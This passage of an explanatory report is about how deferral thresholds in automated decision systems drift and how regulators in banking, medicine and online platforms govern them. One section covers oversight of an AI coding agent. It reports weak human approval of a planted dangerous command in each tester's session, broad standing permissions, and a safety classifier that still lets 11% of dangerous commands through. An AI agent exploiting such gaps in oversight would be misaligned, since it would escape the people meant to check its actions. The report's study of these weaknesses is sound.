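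DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Even accurate sepsis alerts might have been less useful than usual, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

Michigan stopped the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived. Nurses had reported more alerts than they could manage. This was the most extreme way to loosen the threshold, since no score would now trigger an alert. The decision was probably still reasonable. According to DHInsights, the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in data from 2018 and 2019 and rarely found one that staff had not noticed. A higher threshold would have kept some alerts, but the hospital had very little data on COVID-19 patients to help it choose one.

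Slower changes are harder to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested an intensive care sepsis model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010. The study kept the risk threshold at 10% and compared the model's results in that period with its results in 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and wrongly flagged seven more people in the later period. Staff would have seen more alerts and might have concluded that the model had become more cautious, although it was missing more sepsis.

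A sudden shock can also hide a slow decline that began earlier. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of an algorithm used for American veterans, addressed this by measuring drift separately before the pandemic and during its first phase. A hospital that compared only 2016 with 2020 might blame COVID-19 for an older problem and expect that problem to go away when the pandemic ended.

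In London and at Michigan, drift produced more recalls and more alerts, so people soon had a reason to investigate. The overconfident model at the firm produces a shorter queue, which gives reviewers no reason to complain. An alarm on the number of deferrals should therefore respond to an unexplained fall as well as a rise. It should also cover each machine or source of cases separately, because the low Philips rate would have been hard to see in the Swiss programme's overall figure of 18.6%.

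### Reviewers who approve by habit

Reviewers can change what a threshold achieves even when the scores remain accurate. Under the firm's 10% cutoff, people check 5,000 disputes a day, and the system's provisional decision is wrong in 1,000 of them. Careful reviewers leave about 100 of those errors uncorrected. If they approve a quarter of the disputes without really looking, they leave about 325. The extra 225 errors are more than the firm added by raising its cutoff from 6% to 10%, but the number of deferrals doesn't change.

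The firm would see reviewers overrule the system in about 15% of cases instead of 20%, which looks as if the model has improved. A better test is to plant disputes that the system is known to have decided wrongly. If each reviewer got one planted dispute per day, careful staff would miss about one in 50, while staff who approve a quarter of cases at a glance would miss about 13 in 50.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this kind. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software and traditionally asked the user to approve each action. Users approved 97% of these requests, but most commands are harmless, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. An outside research company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused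 it.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of this drop may be because people who click quickly also see more requests. The testers might also have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Even so, a safeguard that misses more than four in five dangerous commands provides much less protection than its place in the process suggests.

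How often users reject a request seems to depend on its type. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of the requests to run a single command. When users review a plan, they give an opinion on something they care about, while a request for permission mostly delays them. An organisation might get more from its reviewers by asking them fewer, more substantial questions.

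### Users who let agents act without asking

Users of an AI agent often set their own deferral threshold. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The gradual rise suggests that trust builds with use. However, approval of every action was the default at the time, so some users may only have been changing a setting they never liked.

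Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions (a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work). Anthropic interprets this as a different way of supervising, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, while beginners check each step before it happens.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small, and there are other reasons to be cautious about it. The most common reason for interrupting was to provide missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. An interruption can also come too late, for example after the agent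 has deleted a file. People who reach 750 sessions are probably those who trusted the agent most to begin with.

Supervising less can still be the right choice if the agent has improved and needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Standing permissions are more worrying, because users tend to forget them. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these users had rules broad enough to allow nearly anything, such as one that permits any program written in Python. A user may add such a rule for one tedious afternoon's work and still have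 it a year later.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for most individual and team plans. A classifier now checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and auto mode ignores the broadest standing permissions. The change loosened the deferral threshold, because far fewer actions now wait for a person, but it may well have made the product safer.

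The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic also commissioned the experiment and benefits when its agent can work longer without stopping. An independent replication in which people work on their own code would be more convincing.

### Drift in organisations

Whole organisations can get used to weaker checks. The best-known account is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its seven crew in 1986. Engineers had designed the booster rockets on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the rubber seals in their joints. When damage appeared after some flights, they investigated it, judged the risk acceptable and carried on. Each safe return made the damage seem more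 normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", and argued that people had mostly followed the rules while the standard behind them became weaker.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond one the organisation runs out of money, beyond another the staff have too much to do, and beyond the third accidents happen. Managers push work away from the financial boundary and workers push it away from the workload boundary, so it moves towards the safety boundary. People can feel costs and workload every day, but they may not know where the safety boundary is until they cross it.

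This could apply to a deferral threshold. Suppose the firm revises its cutoff once a year, and each revision cuts the queue, originally 8,000 disputes, by 10%. After five revisions the queue is down to 4,724 disputes, 59% of the original. Each proposal seems modest because the previous one caused no visible trouble, even if nobody audited the disputes that one automated.

No published study seems to have tested either theory on deferral thresholds. U.S. Bank fits Rasmussen's account fairly well, since it kept its alert caps to save on staff while the number of alerts grew. It fits Vaughan's less well, because the engineers she studied believed they were acting properly, whereas the bank's employees warned of fines and hid the caps from the regulator. The figures for Claude Code show a gradual change across many users, but they don't show whether it led to more harm.

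Both theories also make it easy to see drift everywhere after an accident. An organisation that gradually reduces its checks because its system keeps improving may look like one that is drifting, until someone measures the errors. A fair test would need the threshold histories of many organisations, including those where nothing went wrong. Researchers could then check whether revisions loosen thresholds more often than improvements in the models justify, and whether approvers compare a new value with the last full validation or only with the value it replaces.

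## What laws and regulators require

Most of the controls described so far are voluntary, but the law requires a few of them in some industries. The rules differ on whether a threshold must be documented, whether changing it needs approval, whether someone must test the cases that no one reviews, and whether outsiders see the results.

### New York's rule for monitoring transactions

New York has an unusually specific rule. The state's Department of Financial Services supervises state-chartered banks, branches of foreign banks, cheque cashers and money transmitters. Since January 2017, its Part 504 has covered the software these firms use to spot money laundering and stop payments to people under sanctions. The rule, *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, requires firms to document their thresholds and the assumptions behind them in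 an easily understandable form. They must also keep analysing whether the thresholds are still relevant and have policies that ensure changes are controlled, reported and audited.

By 15 April each year, the board or a senior officer must send NYDFS a finding that the programme complies. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years, but the finding doesn't have to mention any thresholds.

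The NYDFS draft rule of December 2015 would have banned firms from changing a monitoring programme because they lacked the staff to review its alerts, or in order to file fewer suspicious activity reports. According to Skadden's *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate Transaction Monitoring, Filtering* (2016), the final rule dropped this ban. Instead, a firm that has found that part of its programme needs material improvement must document the problem and its plans to fix it, and show inspectors these documents on request. NYDFS also dropped a warning that officers could face criminal penalties for false certifications. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) reports that, in another concession to the industry, the required features now apply only where they are relevant to the firm.

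The ban would have prohibited alert caps like U.S. Bank's, although the rule would not have covered U.S. Bank itself, which has a federal charter. But it would have been hard to enforce, because the same change can be right or wrong depending on the reason for it. A bank that was only short of staff could have given as its reason, in its records, that its reviewers were making more mistakes than it had thought, and NYDFS would have had to prove this false.

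The final rule requires enough funding for a compliant programme, so NYDFS can still challenge a bank that cuts its alerts to match its staff, and the bank would have to explain why the smaller programme was adequate. The rule does not expressly require below-threshold testing. It's hard to see how a bank could properly analyse a threshold without looking at cases below it, but a bank might try to only count alerts.

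### US guidance on models

In April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the use of statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* treats it as good practice to compare a model's output with what later happened, to monitor the model in use and to document it. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get things changed. An approver who could reject the move to 10% would fit that description.

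The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 2021 statement about models used against money laundering. Forvis Mazars' *Implications of the Updated Interagency MRM Guidance* (2026) notes that nothing specific replaced it, so these models now fall under the general guidance.

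Some monitoring systems may not count as models, because the new definition excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. An article in Bank Director, a trade magazine, argues that most anti-money-laundering systems still count as models. That is probably right for software that scores alerts, but less clear for a rule that flags anyone who deposits more than $9,000 in cash three times in a week. A monthly cap on alerts is a staffing decision rather than a model.

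The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so a bank that used a language model to read alerts and close the harmless ones would have to rely on its general risk policies. For now, the simplest and newest ways of deciding which alerts people see have the least specific guidance. The OCC says the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use generative AI and AI agents.

### Changes to medical devices in the United States

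Manufacturers need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many medical devices and to make certain later changes to them. For most devices, a change needs authorisation if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new operating point can easily have such an effect, because it usually reduces missed cases but increases false alarms, or the reverse.

A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for an AI medical device. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests each one must pass, and the risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a separate application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*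 (2025).

In the December 2024 version, the FDA gave the invented example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, and its plan allows this if sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. Suppose the original caught 90% of unstable patients and the margin is two percentage points. An update that caught 89.5% in testing could go ahead if the lower end of its confidence interval was 88.3%, but not if it was 87%.

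Each update is compared with the original device, not the latest version. If each update could lose two points against the previous version, five updates might lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Comparing with the original means the total loss has to stay within two points. A limit on cumulative change would protect the firm in the £50 example in the same way.

The protection has a gap. Many devices are allowed on the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one. By law, a new device must be compared with the earlier device as it was before any changes made under a plan. But once the changed version has been through a later application, new devices can be compared with it, and another series of small losses could begin.

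A manufacturer can also lose the benefit of its plan by departing from the agreed tests. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but needs a new application because it has to judge the results against a different standard from the one it had specified. Selling a device changed in breach of its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the device or ask a court to stop its sale.

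The guidance is weaker on what happens after an update. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will track misdiagnoses, notice worse results in particular groups of patients and return to an earlier version if necessary. It asks those without a plan for monitoring real-world performance to explain why they don't need one. The FDA also recommends that public summaries include the planned changes and the performance the updated device must reach. That is more than a bank's customers can see, but public summaries of AI devices have often lacked basic study details.

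### Device rules in Europe, and the hospital's own choice

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certify most software that helps doctors diagnose disease. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes, and the notified body decides whether they need further assessment. Whether a change to the deferral threshold counts as substantial depends largely on how it affects safety and performance.

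The manufacturer must also monitor its devices after sale. It has to report serious incidents, as well as any statistically significant increase in less serious ones that could alter the balance of benefits and risks. Great Britain introduced similar duties in June 2025. Trend reports could reveal threshold drift, but only if somebody notices the errors. A cancer in an examination that no radiologist read might not be counted for years, and then only if someone traces the missed diagnosis back to the software.

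These duties, like the FDA's, fall mainly on manufacturers. If a product lets hospitals choose the threshold, moving it within the permitted range generally doesn't count as changing the product. When the Capital Region of Denmark raised its limit for single reading from 5 to 7, the screening programme probably had the authority to make that decision itself. Hospitals probably have the same authority when they choose a score for sepsis alerts. A manufacturer may therefore need permission for a small change to its default, while a hospital can make a larger change without it.

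### What European platforms have to report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to publish regular reports on their moderation. Under Article 15, these reports must cover automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by language. The Act requires this breakdown only for the EU's official languages, which exclude Palestinian Arabic. Figures for that dialect would have been useful in 2023, when Meta's classifiers were probably less accurate for it.

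An error rate for half a year gives very little information about a threshold. Suppose a platform removes 2,000 posts a day that score above 90%, and about 5% of them broke no rule. During a ten-day surge, it lowers its threshold to 58% to cope. Over the half-year it removes 764,000 posts, 420,000 of them in those ten days, and about 14% of the total broke no rule. A reader of the platform's report can't tell whether the threshold dropped for ten days or the classifier was wrong 14% of the time all along.

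The figure also depends on how the platform measures mistakes. If it counts only posts restored after an appeal, and one in ten wrongly removed posts is restored that way, it will report an error rate of 1.4% instead of 14%. Neither figure includes harmful posts the classifier missed, because the platform never took them down.

The Commission's public database may be more revealing. Platforms must submit a statement of reasons for each restriction, without personal data, and record whether software made the decision. An outsider could use these records to plot the daily share of fully automated removals. A sudden jump would suggest that a platform had narrowed its review band, although the statements don't include the score or the threshold.

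The Act has a firmer rule on appeals. Article 20 bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. If an EU user had posted the video from Al-Shifa hospital, software alone could not lawfully have rejected the appeal. This minimum level of human review applies however high the classifier's confidence is, even during a surge.

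The largest platforms must also assess the risks their systems create and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors could ask for the history of every threshold, but the Act does not require them to.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its main duties to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that need outside certification, systems that search for a face in a database, and systems that judge creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The Act excludes software for detecting financial fraud from the creditworthiness category and does not list content moderation, so most payment screening and platform moderation fall outside these duties.

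Michigan's unemployment system might also have fallen outside the Act, even though decisions about benefits are on the Act's list. The system used fixed logic, and the preamble says the definition of AI should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, though such software can also wrongly accuse claimants of fraud.

For high-risk systems, several articles bear on thresholds:

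- Developers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance (Article 9).
- The system must record events automatically (Article 12), and both the developer and the organisation using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- People must be able to understand, override and stop the system, and the design should help them avoid relying on it too readily (Article 14).
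- The organisation using the system must give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it (Article 26).
- Developers must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life (Article 72).

Six months is short for some uses. A breast-screening programme that kept its logs for only the minimum period would delete them before most interval cancers appeared, unless other rules on medical records required it to keep them longer.

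When a system identifies someone from their face at a distance, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this requirement disproportionate. The Act does not otherwise set the number of reviewers or limit their workload, so an organisation could assign 4,000 cases a day to one well-trained person with full authority.

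A substantial modification requires a new assessment of the system, but changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, much as under the FDA's plans.

As adopted, the EU AI Act applies most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An organisation would need to check the amended text before relying on either set of dates.

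### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations in any industry from making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person solely by automated means, unless a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

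A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

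The judgment matters for deferral because the Court considered how much influence the score has, not whether a person is involved somewhere in the process. It did not say how often a lender must depart from the score. A low override rate might suggest that reviewers add little, but it could also mean that the score is usually right. Testing reviewers on planted cases with known errors, as described earlier, would better show whether they do more than approve.

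In February 2025 the Court ruled in another credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that people can ask how an automated decision used their data. The company has to explain the procedure in a way they can understand, and a mathematical formula is not enough. The company could, for example, tell them how different data would have changed the result, which may reveal a threshold to someone who fell just short of it.

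These rights correct mistakes only when people use them. If only 10% of wrongly refused customers complain, as in the earlier example, 108 of 120 mistakes a day go uncorrected, and no one is required to estimate how many there are. Britain has since relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more decisions without "meaningful human involvement", provided that people can still ask for a human to intervene. The change does not apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

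### The rules side by side

| Rules | Document the threshold? | Approve or report a change? | Test unreviewed cases? | Do outsiders see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Part 504 | Yes | Internal control and audit | Not expressly, but the firm must keep analysing thresholds | NYDFS, through a yearly finding and inspections |
| US model guidance (2026) | Recommended in general terms | Independent challenge recommended | Comparison with outcomes recommended | Bank examiners |
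| FDA change plans | Planned changes and required performance | FDA approval for significant changes, which can come in advance | Not expressly; the FDA asks about monitoring | FDA, plus public summaries |
| EU and British device rules | As part of the technical documentation | Substantial changes go to the certifying body | No set sample, but incidents and trends must be tracked | Regulators and certifying bodies |
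| Digital Services Act | Only a general description of automated moderation | No specific duty for thresholds | Error rate required, but no set sample of posts left up | The public, auditors and the Commission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main design choices and test criteria | New assessment after a substantial modification | No set sample, but performance must be monitored | Authorities and certifying bodies |
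| GDPR | No specific duty | No | No | The person affected, on request |

The rules are weakest on the third question. Several regimes require monitoring, but none clearly requires an organisation to have people check a random sample of the cases its system decided alone. An organisation can comply with most of these rules by monitoring only the cases that went to a reviewer or led to a complaint or an incident report.

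### Whether the rules work

Nobody seems to have compared how much suspicious activity New York banks missed before and after Part 504, so the best evidence comes from individual enforcement cases. One case concerns the thresholds that Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used when checking whether customers were sending Bitcoin to wallets linked to terrorism. According to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025), when Block's system used data from one of the company's two vendors, it raised an alert only if more than 1% of the recipient's wallet was exposed to such wallets, and blocked the transfer automatically only if the exposure was above 10%.

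NYDFS objected that sending any amount to a terrorist wallet is illegal, and that Block had no risk analysis to support a threshold above zero. The second objection leaves some room for discretion, because a firm that had tested the transfers below 1% might have been able to defend its threshold. A threshold of exactly zero might produce many pointless alerts, since strangers can send tiny sums to a Bitcoin wallet.

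The order also covered other failures, such as weak identity checks, and imposed a $40 million penalty. It lists no violations of Part 504, although that rule covers licensed money transmitters. NYDFS relied instead on broader duties to have risk-based policies and an effective programme. A regulator can evidently punish an unjustified threshold without a rule that mentions thresholds. Enforcement was slow, however, as the period under examination had ended in September 2022.

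Block also had a backlog of alerts, which grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 in 2020. Between early 2021 and September 2022, it took an average of 129 days to turn an alert into a report. Block could have shortened the backlog by raising its alert thresholds, as U.S. Bank in effect did with its caps. Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* calls understaffed compliance teams "low hanging fruit" for regulators and describes the action against Shinhan, a bank where short staffing led to a backlog and late reports.

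Examiners can easily find a backlog, but the queue doesn't show alerts that the software never produced. If regulators mostly punish backlogs, they give banks a reason to loosen their thresholds so that the software produces fewer alerts. An examiner who finds an unusually short queue should probably ask for the threshold history before treating it as a good sign.

Firms don't always fix a problem after being penalized for it. In 2018, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $14.5 million, partly because weaknesses in its automated system had left foreign currency transfers poorly monitored. The firm said it would soon fix the problem but did not. It then failed to adequately monitor more than 50,000 transfers worth over $10 billion in total. It did not tell FinCEN, which found out only through an investigation that followed a routine examination. In August 2026, the firm received a second penalty,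 of $125 million. The fault was a gap in monitoring rather than a changed threshold, but a regulator that had asked for test results in 2019 would probably have caught either.

Regulators punish firms for withholding information. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that Swedbank agreed in July 2026 to pay $50 million for withholding information from the New York Department of Financial Services, separately from any money laundering. Such penalties may deter a bank from hiding its alert caps once an examiner asks, but they have less effect on a bank that has never tested its thresholds and so has no results to withhold.

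Enforcement cases are a biased sample because they include only problems that the rules failed to prevent and regulators later punished. A bank that dropped a plan to cap its alerts because its lawyers objected would never appear in a consent order.

There is even less evidence for the European rules. In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain or support their appeals properly. A human reviewer who sees only the post and the software's decision may well repeat the software's mistake, so the ban on fully automated appeals could achieve little if platforms run appeals badly.

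### Fixed rules or the firm's judgement

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a US anti-money-laundering rule that would give firms more discretion to direct resources to their highest risks. FinCEN's *Key Changes Program NPRM* (2026) presents this as a move away from a "check-the-box" exercise. Federal bank regulators would have to consult FinCEN before some enforcement actions, and supervision would concentrate on significant or systemic failures. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, and in late October Morrison Foerster still described the changes as proposals.

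FinCEN makes a reasonable case. Firms spend their own money on a task that largely benefits the public, and Congress has told them to give more attention to higher-risk customers and activities. A firm that fears a penalty for every missed report may keep staff busy on trivial alerts, or close the accounts of customers it finds troublesome to monitor. FinCEN says closing accounts can push people into services outside the regulated system, where crime is harder to detect. In an earlier consultation, firms complained that more prescriptive rules would raise costs, particularly for small institutions, without catching more crime.

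A threshold fixed by law would also often be wrong. Hospitals needed very different cutoffs on a sepsis score to catch the same share of cases, and a single mammography cutoff did not suit every make of machine. A legal threshold would go out of date with the next model, and money launderers could use it to keep their activity just below the level that gets flagged.

Documentation requirements alone are a weak safeguard. The Treasury secretary has criticised supervisors for a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation", and the U.S. Bank case supports that criticism. The manager in charge of the bank's monitoring software wrote his own validation documents, which would have satisfied a rule that required only a validation report.

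But a firm that knows the risks may still not act on them. U.S. Bank had excellent information from its below-threshold tests but no reason to use it, because it kept the savings on staff while most of the harm from missed reports fell on others. Letting firms set their own thresholds works best where they bear the losses from their mistakes, as a shop does when it accepts a stolen card.

The proposal could also make a bad threshold harder to challenge. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* explains that independent auditors would have to focus on whether a programme is effective and should not substitute their own judgement for the firm's on its design. A bank might say that a high alert threshold is a design decision. Much would depend on whether auditors could still sample the cases below the threshold, because finding that half of them were suspicious would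 be a measurement of effectiveness rather than an auditor's opinion.

The dispute is partly about whether regulators should prescribe the threshold itself or the checks on it. A regulator could let the firm choose the number but require a random sample of unreviewed cases, a record of every change and a report of the results. The firm could then defend any threshold that the evidence supported. These requirements would have exposed U.S. Bank's caps without setting the number of alerts other banks must investigate, and they are close to what NYDFS expected of Block.

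Even a sampling rule would burden small firms more. Suppose a bank wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the alerts its software closed were closed wrongly. If the software closed 100,000 alerts in a year, staff need to check about 300 of them and find no errors. A credit union whose software closed 500 would have to check about 225, or nearly half, which would remove much of the benefit of automation. A regulator could let small institutions pool their results if they use the same software and settings, or accept a looser limit from them. It could also decide that a firm with 500 alerts a year should have someone read them all.
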